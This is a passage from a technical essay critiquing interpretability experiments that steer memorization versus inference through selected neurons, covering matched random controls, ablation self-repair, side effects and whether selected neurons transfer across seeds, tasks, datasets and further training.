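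When a random shift did change a memorized answer, the model usually gave the inferred answer instead (8.4 of the 13.2 percentage points that changed for colours, and 6.3 of 7.9 for addition). A stronger random shift might have flipped many more. Flips toward memory are harder to explain as damage, because a damaged model is very unlikely to produce the right one of ten random codes. GPT-2's 67.6% therefore probably reflects real recall, even if it comes from only a few dozen prompts.

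The published version has a second baseline, for LLaMA with adapters. Huang and colleagues picked the same number of neurons at random and shifted each by an amount drawn uniformly between $-v$ and $v$, where $v$ is the largest shift used in the targeted intervention. Every output was then "Other", so the baseline never steered the model to either answer.

These random shifts are much larger than the targeted ones. A uniform draw between $-v$ and $v$ has a root-mean-square size of $v/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58v$, whereas the targeted shifts reach $v$ only at their maximum. LLaMA 3.2-3B has 28 layers of 3,072 coordinates, so 5% of them is about 4,300. If the targeted shifts followed a bell curve around zero, the largest of 4,300 would be about 3.7 times their root-mean-square size, and the random shifts would be about twice as large overall ($3.7 \times 0.58 \approx 2.1$). The real gap is probably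 wider, because the NMD grows with depth. The largest shift most likely comes from a late layer, and the baseline draws from the same range in early layers, where the targeted shifts are close to zero.

A baseline that breaks every output would have a 0% success rate whether or not the selected neurons were special, so its failure is not evidence that their effect is specific. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which briefly silences neurons to judge whether a model can stop reasoning, avoids this mistake by rejecting any case in which random interventions change the output substantially, even if intervening on the selected neurons changes it much more.

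### What a matched control requires

A fair control changes the same number of neurons, in the same layers, by the same amount. The amount is the hardest to match. Suppose an experimenter zeroes ten highly active MLP neurons, like those Yan and colleagues selected, and compares the effect with that of zeroing ten random neurons. If most of the random neurons are nearly inactive on the prompt, zeroing them removes almost no activation.

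Matching the neurons one by one isn't enough either. Ten output vectors of length 1 that point the same way add up to a vector of length 10, but ten that point in unrelated directions add up to a length of only about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. It is better to match the length of the total change to the residual stream:

$$\|\Delta h\| = \Big\|\sum_{i \in S} (a_i' - a_i)\,v_i\Big\|$$

The 2024 baseline matched this length within each layer if the shuffled shifts stayed in their own layers, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether they did. Even if they did, the total shifts could differ in length, because shifts to the residual stream add up across layers. If the same coordinates moved the same way at 25 successive layers, the total would be about 25 times as long as one layer's shift, while unrelated random shifts would add up to only about 5 times that length ($\sqrt{25}$). This may be why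 the random shifts broke so few outputs.

Another option is to measure each shift in the neuron's own standard deviations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this for neurons that serve a single language, and compares each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer, shifted by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons did little damage to either the target language or the others (0.013 for each), and shifting the selected neurons did even less damage to the others (0.006). In SmolLM3-3B, the damage to the target language was 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones.

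*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, includes a control that keeps the size of every change but randomizes its sign. For Vicky's colour, this would mean shifting the selected coordinates by their usual amounts, but up or down at random. If the random shifts flipped as many answers as the steering did, the flips would come from disturbing those coordinates and not from pushing them toward inference.

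Even a perfectly matched random direction is a weak control. In a residual stream with 1,024 coordinates, a random vector typically has only about 3% of its length ($1/\sqrt{1024}$) along any particular direction, such as the one that separates "crimson" from "red". A stronger control would be a shift of the same length in a meaningful direction, such as the average difference between stories about eagles and stories about wolves.

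The number of random draws matters too. *DV-Lens* (2026), which intervenes on weight matrices, had a success rate of 30.82% with targeted changes and 3.13% with random changes of the same size. Each comparison used one random draw, so it doesn't measure how much the control varies from draw to draw, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A selected group that is no better than a random one will still beat all $K$ random groups with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 17% for five draws and 5% for 19.

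*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared the selected edit with five random edits per model, which it describes as too few for a proper test. Some results still clearly showed no advantage for the selected edit. With thinking mode on, the model E2B got stuck in a loop in 1 of 48 texts after the selected edit, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a single chosen neuron controlled the output every time, and none of ten random neurons from the same layer ever did. With only ten tested, the 95% interval for the share of random neurons that could take control extends to 28%. But the model still produced coherent text, such as correct additions or fluent English, during the random-neuron interventions, so their failure to steer it is more informative than a result of 100% "Other".

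Random controls sometimes show that intervening on the selected neurons has little more effect than intervening on random ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) intervened on neurons that predict false medical answers. The selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 and random ones by 0.008, and the 95% interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096.

### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

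A group of neurons can beat a random group and still carry nothing specific to the question. Yavuz found such a group in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He selected twelve MLP neurons from layers 14 and 21 by the effect of zeroing them, and he intervened only at the last token of the prompt. The group passed the usual checks:

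- Zeroing the twelve neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%. Zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.
- The neurons' effects added up. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of any subset almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$).
- The effects carried over. The subsets that had the largest effects on one wording also had the largest effects on others (rank correlation 0.96–1.00), and zeroing the group on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%.

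Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with the values the same neurons had on other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The neurons made almost the same contribution to every question, so the model can't be using them to identify Paris as the answer. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after he swapped the two options, which suggests it has a general role in answering questions of this kind.

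A random control tests whether the selected neurons matter more than others. Yavuz's second control, which he calls content-matched, tests whether it matters which prompt their activations come from. The selected neurons could make a model better or worse at a whole task without being involved in how it arrives at a particular answer.

The ranking that Huang and colleagues use would pass over such constant neurons, but a content-matched control would still be useful for their task. An experimenter could take a story in which the model recalled "red" and replace the values of the selected coordinates with their values from a story about a different person. In one test, the model would have recalled the colour in that second story, and in the other test it would have inferred it. If the coordinates carry the choice between memory and inference, only the values from the inference story should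 lead to "crimson". If the values from the recall story also do, the model is reacting to the replacement itself.

### How much of a group the effect needs

Yavuz followed up a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. According to Yavuz, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

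The example comes from an October 2026 essay by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the audit behind this estimate preliminary, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

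Goodfire's random control is sensible, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether a different group would have worked as well. To study this in smaller models, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba, which he calls the bridge, and the second to Scar. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only about half of the combined questions. He kept the combined questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

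For each of these chains, he selected twelve neurons and copied in their activations from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He repeated this for every subset of the twelve, or $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets per group. In the table, a drop in the margin of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the bridge.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
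| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by the selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median fall in the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median fall with activations from a different chain's question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
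| Median fall when the same neurons act on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Activations from an unrelated question, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, lowered the margin about half as much as activations from the right question. Roughly half the effect is therefore a disruption of the correct answer that has nothing to do with Simba. The random control alone makes the effect look entirely specific.

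The rest does seem to depend on the bridge. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. When Yavuz instead zeroed a group selected for that purpose, the answer's logit fell more, by 5.4, and the bridge's rose less, by 2.7. When asked which country the painter of the Mona Lisa was born in, Qwen3-1.7B normally answers "Italy". Its answer began "Leonardo da Vinci" with patching and was "France" with zeroing, which would count as "Other".

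The full group was rarely needed to flip the answer. On the Lion King chain, the answer flipped with four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, and in 8 of the 28 flipped chains a single neuron was enough. These counts are best cases, because a group of twelve has 495 subsets of four and only one of them has to flip the answer. The effect grew smoothly as more neurons were patched in, with no sign of a threshold.

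In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. If the neurons' effects simply added up, this could happen only when the whole group lowered the margin by more than 200%. The median reduction was below that in Llama and Gemma, yet seven chains in each model had such subsets, so the neurons must partly duplicate each other's effects. Subsets also achieved, on average, only about 80% of the sum of their neurons' separate effects.

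Separate subsets were much more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that many different interventions would flip a low-margin answer. The matched pairs in the colour and addition tasks probably come from such low-margin prompts, so a high flip rate there doesn't show that only the selected coordinates could have flipped the answers.

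The selected neurons were specific to their chain. Subsets of them ranked almost identically on rewordings of the same question (correlations of 0.97–0.98), but the neurons lowered the margin by only 9–18% on other chains. So they don't control, across chains, whether the model stops at the first step or goes on to the second. A steering method that has to work on many prompts needs something with a more general effect.

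Yavuz tested only models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, using at most 11 chains per model. For the random control, he drew one set of twelve neurons per question. Even if the 32 tests in the three models were independent, finding no flips would be compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 11%. He intervened only at the last token, so the results don't cover what the model computes at earlier positions. He also didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because Qwen3-32B was too large for his hardware.

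### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a slightly later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the probability of the most likely token, also lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation.

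Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, then the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair has been found in models of many sizes and families on ordinary text. It varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the direct effect, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. An experimenter therefore can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

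Part of the repair involves no other component at all. The model divides its final vector by a factor $S$, proportional to the vector's length, before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

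For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then falls by only $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The change in scale also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, zeroing the head always reduced the scaling factor, while replacing its output with that from another text did so 91% of the time.

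Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair is already there before the ablation. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total margin between "true" and "false". They moved these core neurons from their value on one statement, $a(x)$, toward their value on its partner, $a(x')$. Any replacement value $a'$ is then a dose

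$$k = \frac{a' - a(x)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where 0 leaves the neuron alone and 1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $k = 3$, or three times the swap. On the false statement it gives $k = -2$, which pushes the neuron away from its partner's value. The same ablation therefore reverses one signal and exaggerates the other.

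The calculation also explains Yavuz's capital-city neurons. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so setting them to zero changed them about twenty times as much as switching to another question would.

As the dose rose from 0 to 1, the contributions of most later components changed linearly. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the core neurons, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the core neurons' verdict in the normal model and oppose it less as the verdict weakens. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from lowering the margin by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7 as the dose increased. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at other doses well (out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). When ablation removes the verdict's main support, much of the "repair" therefore comes from the counterweights opposing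 the verdict less.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because swapping one typical activation for another may not shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one task and one output token. They also chose the later components because the words those components promote or suppress related to truth, and this choice may make compensating components look more common than they are.

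*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As it removed, one at a time, ten attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt, heads that suppress copying gradually did so less, and backup heads contributed more. The backup heads didn't respond when it cut only the direct connections from the ten heads to them, so at least some of the compensation takes an indirect route through the network.

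A weak steering effect doesn't prove that the selected neurons are unimportant, because the rest of the model may compensate for the intervention. Random controls don't remove this problem, because the compensation may be stronger for neurons that do something. In the MambaVision study, compensation depended on what the ablated part of the model computed, not on the size of the disturbance. If the same holds in language models, random neurons trigger less compensation than selected ones, and the difference between the two groups understates the selected neurons' role.

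Shifting a memorizing run by $\alpha$ times the NMD is, on average, a dose of $k = \alpha$, so the shifts with $\alpha = 5$ in Huang and colleagues' experiments are five times a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components respond in proportion to the dose only up to $k = 1$ and then level off. Results at $\alpha = 5$ are therefore weak evidence of how the neurons work together in the normal model.

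### Side effects on other text and tasks

An intervention can change only the right neurons and still harm the model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues don't report any test on unrelated text or tasks. Such a test would mean little for GPT-2, which they trained from scratch on only the puzzles and sums. It would matter more for LLaMA 3.2-3B, which already had a full range of abilities, and the intervention shifts 5–10% of its coordinates. Some damage elsewhere seems likely, given "Other" rates of 8–33% on the target tasks.

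The simplest test is to run the intervention on ordinary text and compare the model's predictions with and without it. If $P$ is the original distribution over the next token and $P'$ the distribution under steering, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

The divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention is zero when the predictions are identical, and it rises above zero when probabilities change, even if the most probable token stays the same. Averaging it over many positions gives one number for the general disturbance.

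This number can also help match the controls. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models toward a particular language, tunes its control interventions until they change the output distribution as much as the real one does, measured once by KL divergence and once by entropy (how spread out the probabilities are). For LLaMA's planted tasks, one could similarly scale the random shifts until they disturb the model's output on ordinary text as much as the targeted shifts do, and then compare the flip rates. This would avoid both the mild 2024 baseline and the destructive later one.

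Average disturbance can hide the loss of a particular ability, so the tests should also include tasks that the intervention could plausibly affect. A shift toward inference could weaken ordinary factual recall, such as naming the capital of Poland, while a shift toward memory could weaken arithmetic and reading comprehension. A random control is useful here too. In the language-neuron study, shifting the selected neurons damaged other languages less than random shifts did.

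Long outputs need their own checks because small disturbances at each token can add up. In the study of repetition loops, E2B with its thinking mode on finished its text naturally 69% of the time after the selected edit, compared with 88% after random ones. It also produced an average of 39.5 distinct items instead of 47.9. Counting only loops would have missed this damage, and counting only flips could miss similar damage. *Prune to Probe* limits such damage by intervening only during short probes and, on multiple-choice questions, while the model gives its final answer.

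## Checking that the neurons carry over to other data, tasks and training runs

An intervention can be specific on the prompts and the model that an experimenter used and still fail everywhere else. Huang and colleagues conclude that their neurons reflect generalizable patterns and not artefacts of one dataset. "Generalizable" can mean at least six things here, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others:

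- **New prompts.** The neurons still steer Vicky's puzzle after someone rewords it.
- **A new training seed.** They still work after someone repeats the training from a different random starting point.
- **New data.** They still work if the model has learned that Vicky is green, or has learned ten other codes.
- **A new task.** Neurons found with sums also steer the colour puzzle.
- **Further training.** They still work after the developer trains the model some more.
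- **Another model.** Here usually only the method can carry over, because nothing ties neuron 500 of one model to neuron 500 of an unrelated one.

Huang and colleagues tested a new seed and a new task, both on LLaMA 3.2-3B with adapters. The table gives the share of answers that flipped. For the last column, they used the original adapter and applied the selected coordinates' shifts to randomly chosen coordinates.

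| Task steered | Direction | Task's own neurons | Same neurons, retrained adapter | Neurons from the other task | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | memorized → inferred | 65.9% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Colours | inferred → memorized | 50.9% | 54.8% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Addition | memorized → inferred | 92.3% | 77.1% | 15.4% | 0% (all "Other") |
| Addition | inferred → memorized | 66.7% | 57.4% | 9.3% | 0% (all "Other") |

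### A new training seed

Huang and colleagues trained a second adapter, changing only the random seed, and steered it with the neurons they had selected using the first. The flip rates stayed close to the originals on the colour task and fell by 9 and 15 points on the addition task. Judging from the percentages, each test of the second adapter used somewhere from 35 to 56 prompts, few enough that those falls could be chance.

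The test is narrow because LLaMA's pretrained weights stayed frozen. The adapter adds about 2.3 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model's total, so any second adapter has to work through the same pretrained layers as the first. The second adapter also learned the same colours for the same names and the same ten codes, so neurons that respond only to those codes would pass. Testing whether the neurons carry over to other data would require training the second adapter on different colours and codes while keeping the neurons selected with the first.

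The frozen weights also make the test possible. If Huang and colleagues had trained a second GPT-2 from scratch, its coordinates would have had no particular relation to the first model's, so reusing the list of neurons would have made no sense.

The neurons carried over, but Huang and colleagues had to search again for the best settings. The new settings used a strength of 3 instead of 5 for colours and half as many coordinates for addition. Outputs that matched neither answer fell from 8–33% with the first adapter to 0–7%, so the original settings may have been stronger than necessary.

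The results for steering toward memory are the more convincing ones. After steering, the second adapter gave the right code on 57.4% of the addition prompts that it would otherwise have worked out, which a damaged model would hardly ever do by accident. On the colour task it gave a stored colour 54.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for random shifts of the first adapter. The 62.5% rate for steering toward inference is much weaker evidence, since random shifts did better.

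Huang and colleagues could also have selected neurons afresh on the second adapter and counted how many were the same. Two random selections that each contain a share $p$ of all coordinates overlap, on average, by about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

with overlap measured as it was for the false-answer neurons. For 5% selections this is 2.6%, so even a modest real overlap would stand out.

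### From one task to the other

Intervening on the addition neurons flipped 65.9% of the memorized colours to inferred ones, the same share as intervening on the colour task's own neurons. Random neurons flipped 73.2%, so the match is not good evidence of transfer. If the totals are the smallest that fit these percentages, the counts are 27 of 41 for both selected groups and 30 of 41 for the random one. Nearly any disturbance of this size seems to make LLaMA infer the colour from the story. Huang and colleagues note the model's strong bias toward inference on this task, but they still count the 65.9% as successful transfer.

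The shift toward memory is better evidence. Shifting the addition neurons produced a stored colour on 22.8% of prompts, probably 13 of 57, compared with about 1 of 56 for random neurons. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance. Some of the 13 may be lucky guesses, since five of the 24 colours count as stored for each name, but judging by the number of "Other" outputs, probably only two or three are. The comparison isn't exact, because the addition neurons needed a strength of 8 and the random neurons were shifted at 5.

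In the opposite direction, very little carried over. Colour neurons flipped 15.4% of memorized codes to sums and 9.3% of sums to codes. Huang and colleagues argue that even these rates beat chance, but their baseline is the set of large uniform shifts that broke every output. An intervention that did almost nothing would beat that baseline if it happened to flip a few prompts on which the model was nearly undecided. The colour neurons came close to doing nothing, since 69.2% of the memorized codes and 87.0% of the sums stayed the same. The 15.4% is probably 2 prompts out of 13, with a 95% interval from 4% to 42%. A useful baseline would be random shifts gentle enough to leave most outputs unchanged, and there is none for LLaMA's addition task.

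Huang and colleagues suggest that addition is the more constrained task and so yields neurons with a clearer role. Steering strength is another possible explanation. Their search selected a strength of 8 for steering colours and 1 for steering addition, so the transfer that worked also used a much greater strength.

There may also be a simpler reason why anything carried over. In both tasks, the stored answer depends only on the end of the prompt (Vicky's name, or the final two numbers), while the inferred answer needs information from further back. A shift that made the model attend less to earlier tokens would favour the stored answer in both tasks, whether or not the model has anything like a memory mode. Planting the codes on the first two numbers instead of the last two would distinguish the two explanations.

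The cipher task could have tested transfer more closely. Like addition, it attaches random codes to certain endings, so if addition neurons control recall, they should work there too. Huang and colleagues report results only for neurons selected on the cipher task itself. Toward inference, these flipped 30.8% of outputs and random neurons flipped 25.6%, a difference of about 2 prompts in 39. Toward memory, they flipped 29.4% and random neurons flipped none. The method therefore extended to a third task, but in LLaMA the selected neurons clearly beat random ones only toward memory, as on the colour task.

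### Base model or adapter

Huang and colleagues tested whether the signal that separates the two behaviours was already in the pretrained model, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of the planted data. The adapters modify the query and value projections, two weight matrices in each attention block. For these projections, the researchers computed the neuron-wise mean difference separately for the output of the frozen matrix and the output of the adapter. Nearly all the large differences were in the frozen part, and the researchers take this to mean that the signal originates in the pretrained model.

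That doesn't follow. With an adapter attached, a projection computes

$$q = W h + s\,B A h$$

where $h$ is the input to the block, $W$ the frozen matrix, $A$ and $B$ the adapter's two narrow matrices, and $s$ a fixed scale (4 with their settings). Let $\delta$ be the average input in the generalizing runs minus the average input in the memorizing runs. The two mean differences are then

$$\mathrm{NMD}_{\text{base}} = W\delta, \qquad \mathrm{NMD}_{\text{adapter}} = s\,BA\,\delta$$

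Each is the same $\delta$ multiplied by a different matrix. The frozen matrix has the larger effect on $\delta$, as one would expect, because an adapter is a small correction to a large matrix. The comparison doesn't show where $\delta$ came from, and the adapters in earlier layers may have produced it.

Suppose the adapter in layer 5 creates a difference of 0.1 between the two kinds of run. In layer 6, the frozen matrix multiplies this difference by 5 and the adapter multiplies it by 0.2. The mean difference is then 0.5 for the base model and 0.02 for the adapter, although there would be no difference without the adapter in layer 5.

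The pretrained LLaMA had never seen the codes, so the adapters must contribute something. But they may also use mechanisms the pretrained model already had, such as a general tendency to rely on the prompt or on stored facts. One could test this directly by switching off all the adapters, running the same matched pairs, and checking whether the selected coordinates still differ between the prompts that led to memorized answers and those that led to inferred ones.

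Other studies have avoided this problem. To find where their false-answer neurons originated, Gao and colleagues tested how well the neurons transfer back to the pretrained model, where no later training can supply the signal. Du and colleagues patched activations from before memorization into the later network to measure what the training in between had added, which can't be measured by comparing mean differences within the trained model.

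### Other datasets and other kinds of text

Cavus and colleagues recommend five checks for any claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons, including whether the neurons overlap across datasets and models. They searched for false-answer neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately on each of their three question sets. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, an overlap of 0.29. The trivia and web-question selections shared one, and the biomedical and web-question selections shared none.

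Cavus and colleagues test these overlaps against random selection from all 348,160 neurons and get extremely small probabilities ($2.4 \times 10^{-17}$ for the four shared neurons). This test is easy to pass. Two random selections of 10 and 8 neurons would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, so even a single match is significant. It is more informative to compare the overlaps with the overlap from repeating the same selection. Repeating the trivia selection on redrawn training data gave an overlap of 0.47, so the 0.29 overlap with a different dataset is more than half of what one could hope for.

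A classifier trained on any one of the three question sets did better than chance on the other two, although no neuron appeared in all three selections. Different neurons apparently carry much the same information, as one would expect given the many close substitutes that Cavus and colleagues found.

They also compared Gemma's trivia neurons with the biomedical neurons of MedGemma, a medical model from the same family. The two selections shared three neurons, an overlap of 0.23, even though the model and the questions were both different. The steering results were weaker. Setting MedGemma's seven neurons to zero lowered its accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers raised it to 50.4%, a larger change in the opposite direction.

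For verbatim recall, the best evidence on transfer concerns attention heads, not neurons. Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output in turn with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how far the text departed from the memorized passage. They ranked the heads and compared the top 20% across passages and across domains, such as code and ordinary prose. Two random selections of that size overlap by 11%.

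| Model | Passages from the same domain | Two different domains | Heads in the top 20% for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 58% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94% | 23% | 0.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

In the larger models, the top heads for two different domains overlap by 14–23%. This is more than chance, about twice as much for the OLMo 3 models, but far less than the overlap within one domain. An intervention that stops a model from reciting code may therefore do much less to stop it from reciting emails. Important heads were distributed across the layers in a similar way within a model family, with a similarity close to 0.9 for the Pythia models, but the distribution differed between families. At best, then, researchers can learn from one model roughly which layers to search in others of the same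 family.

### Neurons for correct reasoning

The most extensive test of reusing the same neurons on other benchmarks comes from Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. Their method, AdaRAS, aims to make a model's reasoning more reliable. It separates correct from incorrect reasoning, which is a different contrast from inference and memory, but the procedure is close to that of Huang and colleagues:

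1. Let the model answer the same question several times, and pair correct attempts with incorrect ones.
2. For each MLP neuron, average the activation over all the tokens of an attempt, and subtract the average for incorrect attempts from the average for correct ones.
3. Keep only neurons whose average activation is positive in one group and negative in the other, and take the 50 with the largest differences (about 0.03% of the total).
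4. While the model answers a new question, add between 0.1 and 0.3 times this difference to each neuron, at every token.
5. Do this only if a small classifier, which reads the model's activations on the prompt, predicts that the model will get the question wrong.

Dong and colleagues first selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B separately for each benchmark. They then reused a single set of neurons, found on 15 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The other benchmarks include school and competition mathematics and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP), each of which also has a version with stricter tests.

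| Benchmark | Questions | Unsteered | Its own neurons | AIME neurons | Extra correct answers with AIME neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.80% | 86.40% | 87.40% | 13 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.32% | 89.08% | 89.39% | 14 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 65.93% | 70.33% | 71.43% | 5 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 77.18% | 79.19% | 80.54% | 5 |
| HumanEval+ | 149 | 69.80% | 73.15% | 73.15% | 5 |
| MBPP | 378 | 68.78% | 72.22% | 72.75% | 15 |
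| MBPP+ | 378 | 58.20% | 60.58% | 61.11% | 11 |

The AIME neurons did at least as well as each benchmark's own neurons, even on programming. Dong and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on the task. The gains over the unsteered model are small but all positive. The advantage over a benchmark's own neurons is at most five questions, so a cautious reading is that the source of the neurons made no difference.

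Only part of the method carried over, though. Dong and colleagues trained the classifier that determines when to steer on each benchmark's own training questions where these existed, and on a related benchmark otherwise. They searched for the steering strength but don't say which questions they used.

The gains on AIME itself are also uncertain. Steering raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 47.8% to 60.9%, but that is 3 more correct answers on a 23-question test. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy to 34.8%, or 3 fewer correct answers. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt lowered the unsteered model's score by 4 answers, more than steering had raised it. Without the phrase, steering still helped on the 2024 problems but made no difference on the 2025 ones. Steering helped in seven of the eight comparisons that Dong and colleagues ran with and without the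 phrase.

Those figures come from runs in which the model always picks its most probable next token. For a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same family, Dong and colleagues also sampled tokens at random, as the model's developers recommend, and averaged four runs. Without random sampling, steering raised accuracy from 56.5% to 65.2% on the 2024 problems and from 63.6% to 77.3% on the 2025 ones. With random sampling, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.0% and from 75.0% to 76.1%, or one more correct answer in 92 attempts and one more in 88. If steering adds this little on the kind of problem the neurons came from, the small gains on other benchmarks need repeated runs to confirm them.

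A correct answer can come from memory rather than inference. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorized benchmark answers in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the smaller Qwen3 models also show these signs, some of the 13 extra correct answers on MATH-500 could come from better recall. To count as generalization neurons, AdaRAS neurons would have to raise scores on new questions without affecting recall of memorized answers.

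### After further training

Developers keep training their models, so a list of neurons or a steering direction may go out of date. Nabi tested this for the direction that separates mathematics problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. He computed it in the original model and in a public version that someone else had trained further on school mathematics with reinforcement learning.

The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers. (A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.) The directions agreed closely in the first layers and least around layer 15, where the cosine fell to 0.17. Using the weights of a linear probe instead of the difference between averages gave nearly the same result, 0.445. Yet a probe trained on the new model still separated the two kinds of question with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.75%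 before.

The two findings are compatible. The probe's accuracy depends only on whether some direction separates the groups, so it can stay high even if training moves that direction, but steering depends on which direction it is. With a cosine of 0.45 between the old and new directions, a shift of length 1 along the old direction moves the model by 0.45 along the new one and by $\sqrt{1-0.45^2} \approx 0.89$ at right angles to it. Steering along the old direction would therefore give less than half of the intended push and a larger unintended one.

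Part of the change may come from imprecise estimates. Within the original model, the two ways of computing the direction had an average cosine of only 0.85 with each other, and about 0.73 near layer 15, although both separated the questions perfectly. So even an unchanged model wouldn't necessarily give a cosine of 1. The vocabulary of the two groups also differs so much that some direction will separate them in almost any version of the model. Nabi compared directions without steering anything, so his results don't show how much steering with an old direction would still affect the model.

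*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improve mathematics scores and swapped them between related models. Vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned models gave the related base models between 28% and 74% of the gain from the base models' own vectors. So a good part of the effect survives further training, but not all of it.

Measuring the cosine similarity between steering vectors is a poor substitute for testing whether they work on other data. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed vectors from several datasets, meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on another even though it pointed in a different direction from the other datasets' vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions,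 but steering with them had no effect.

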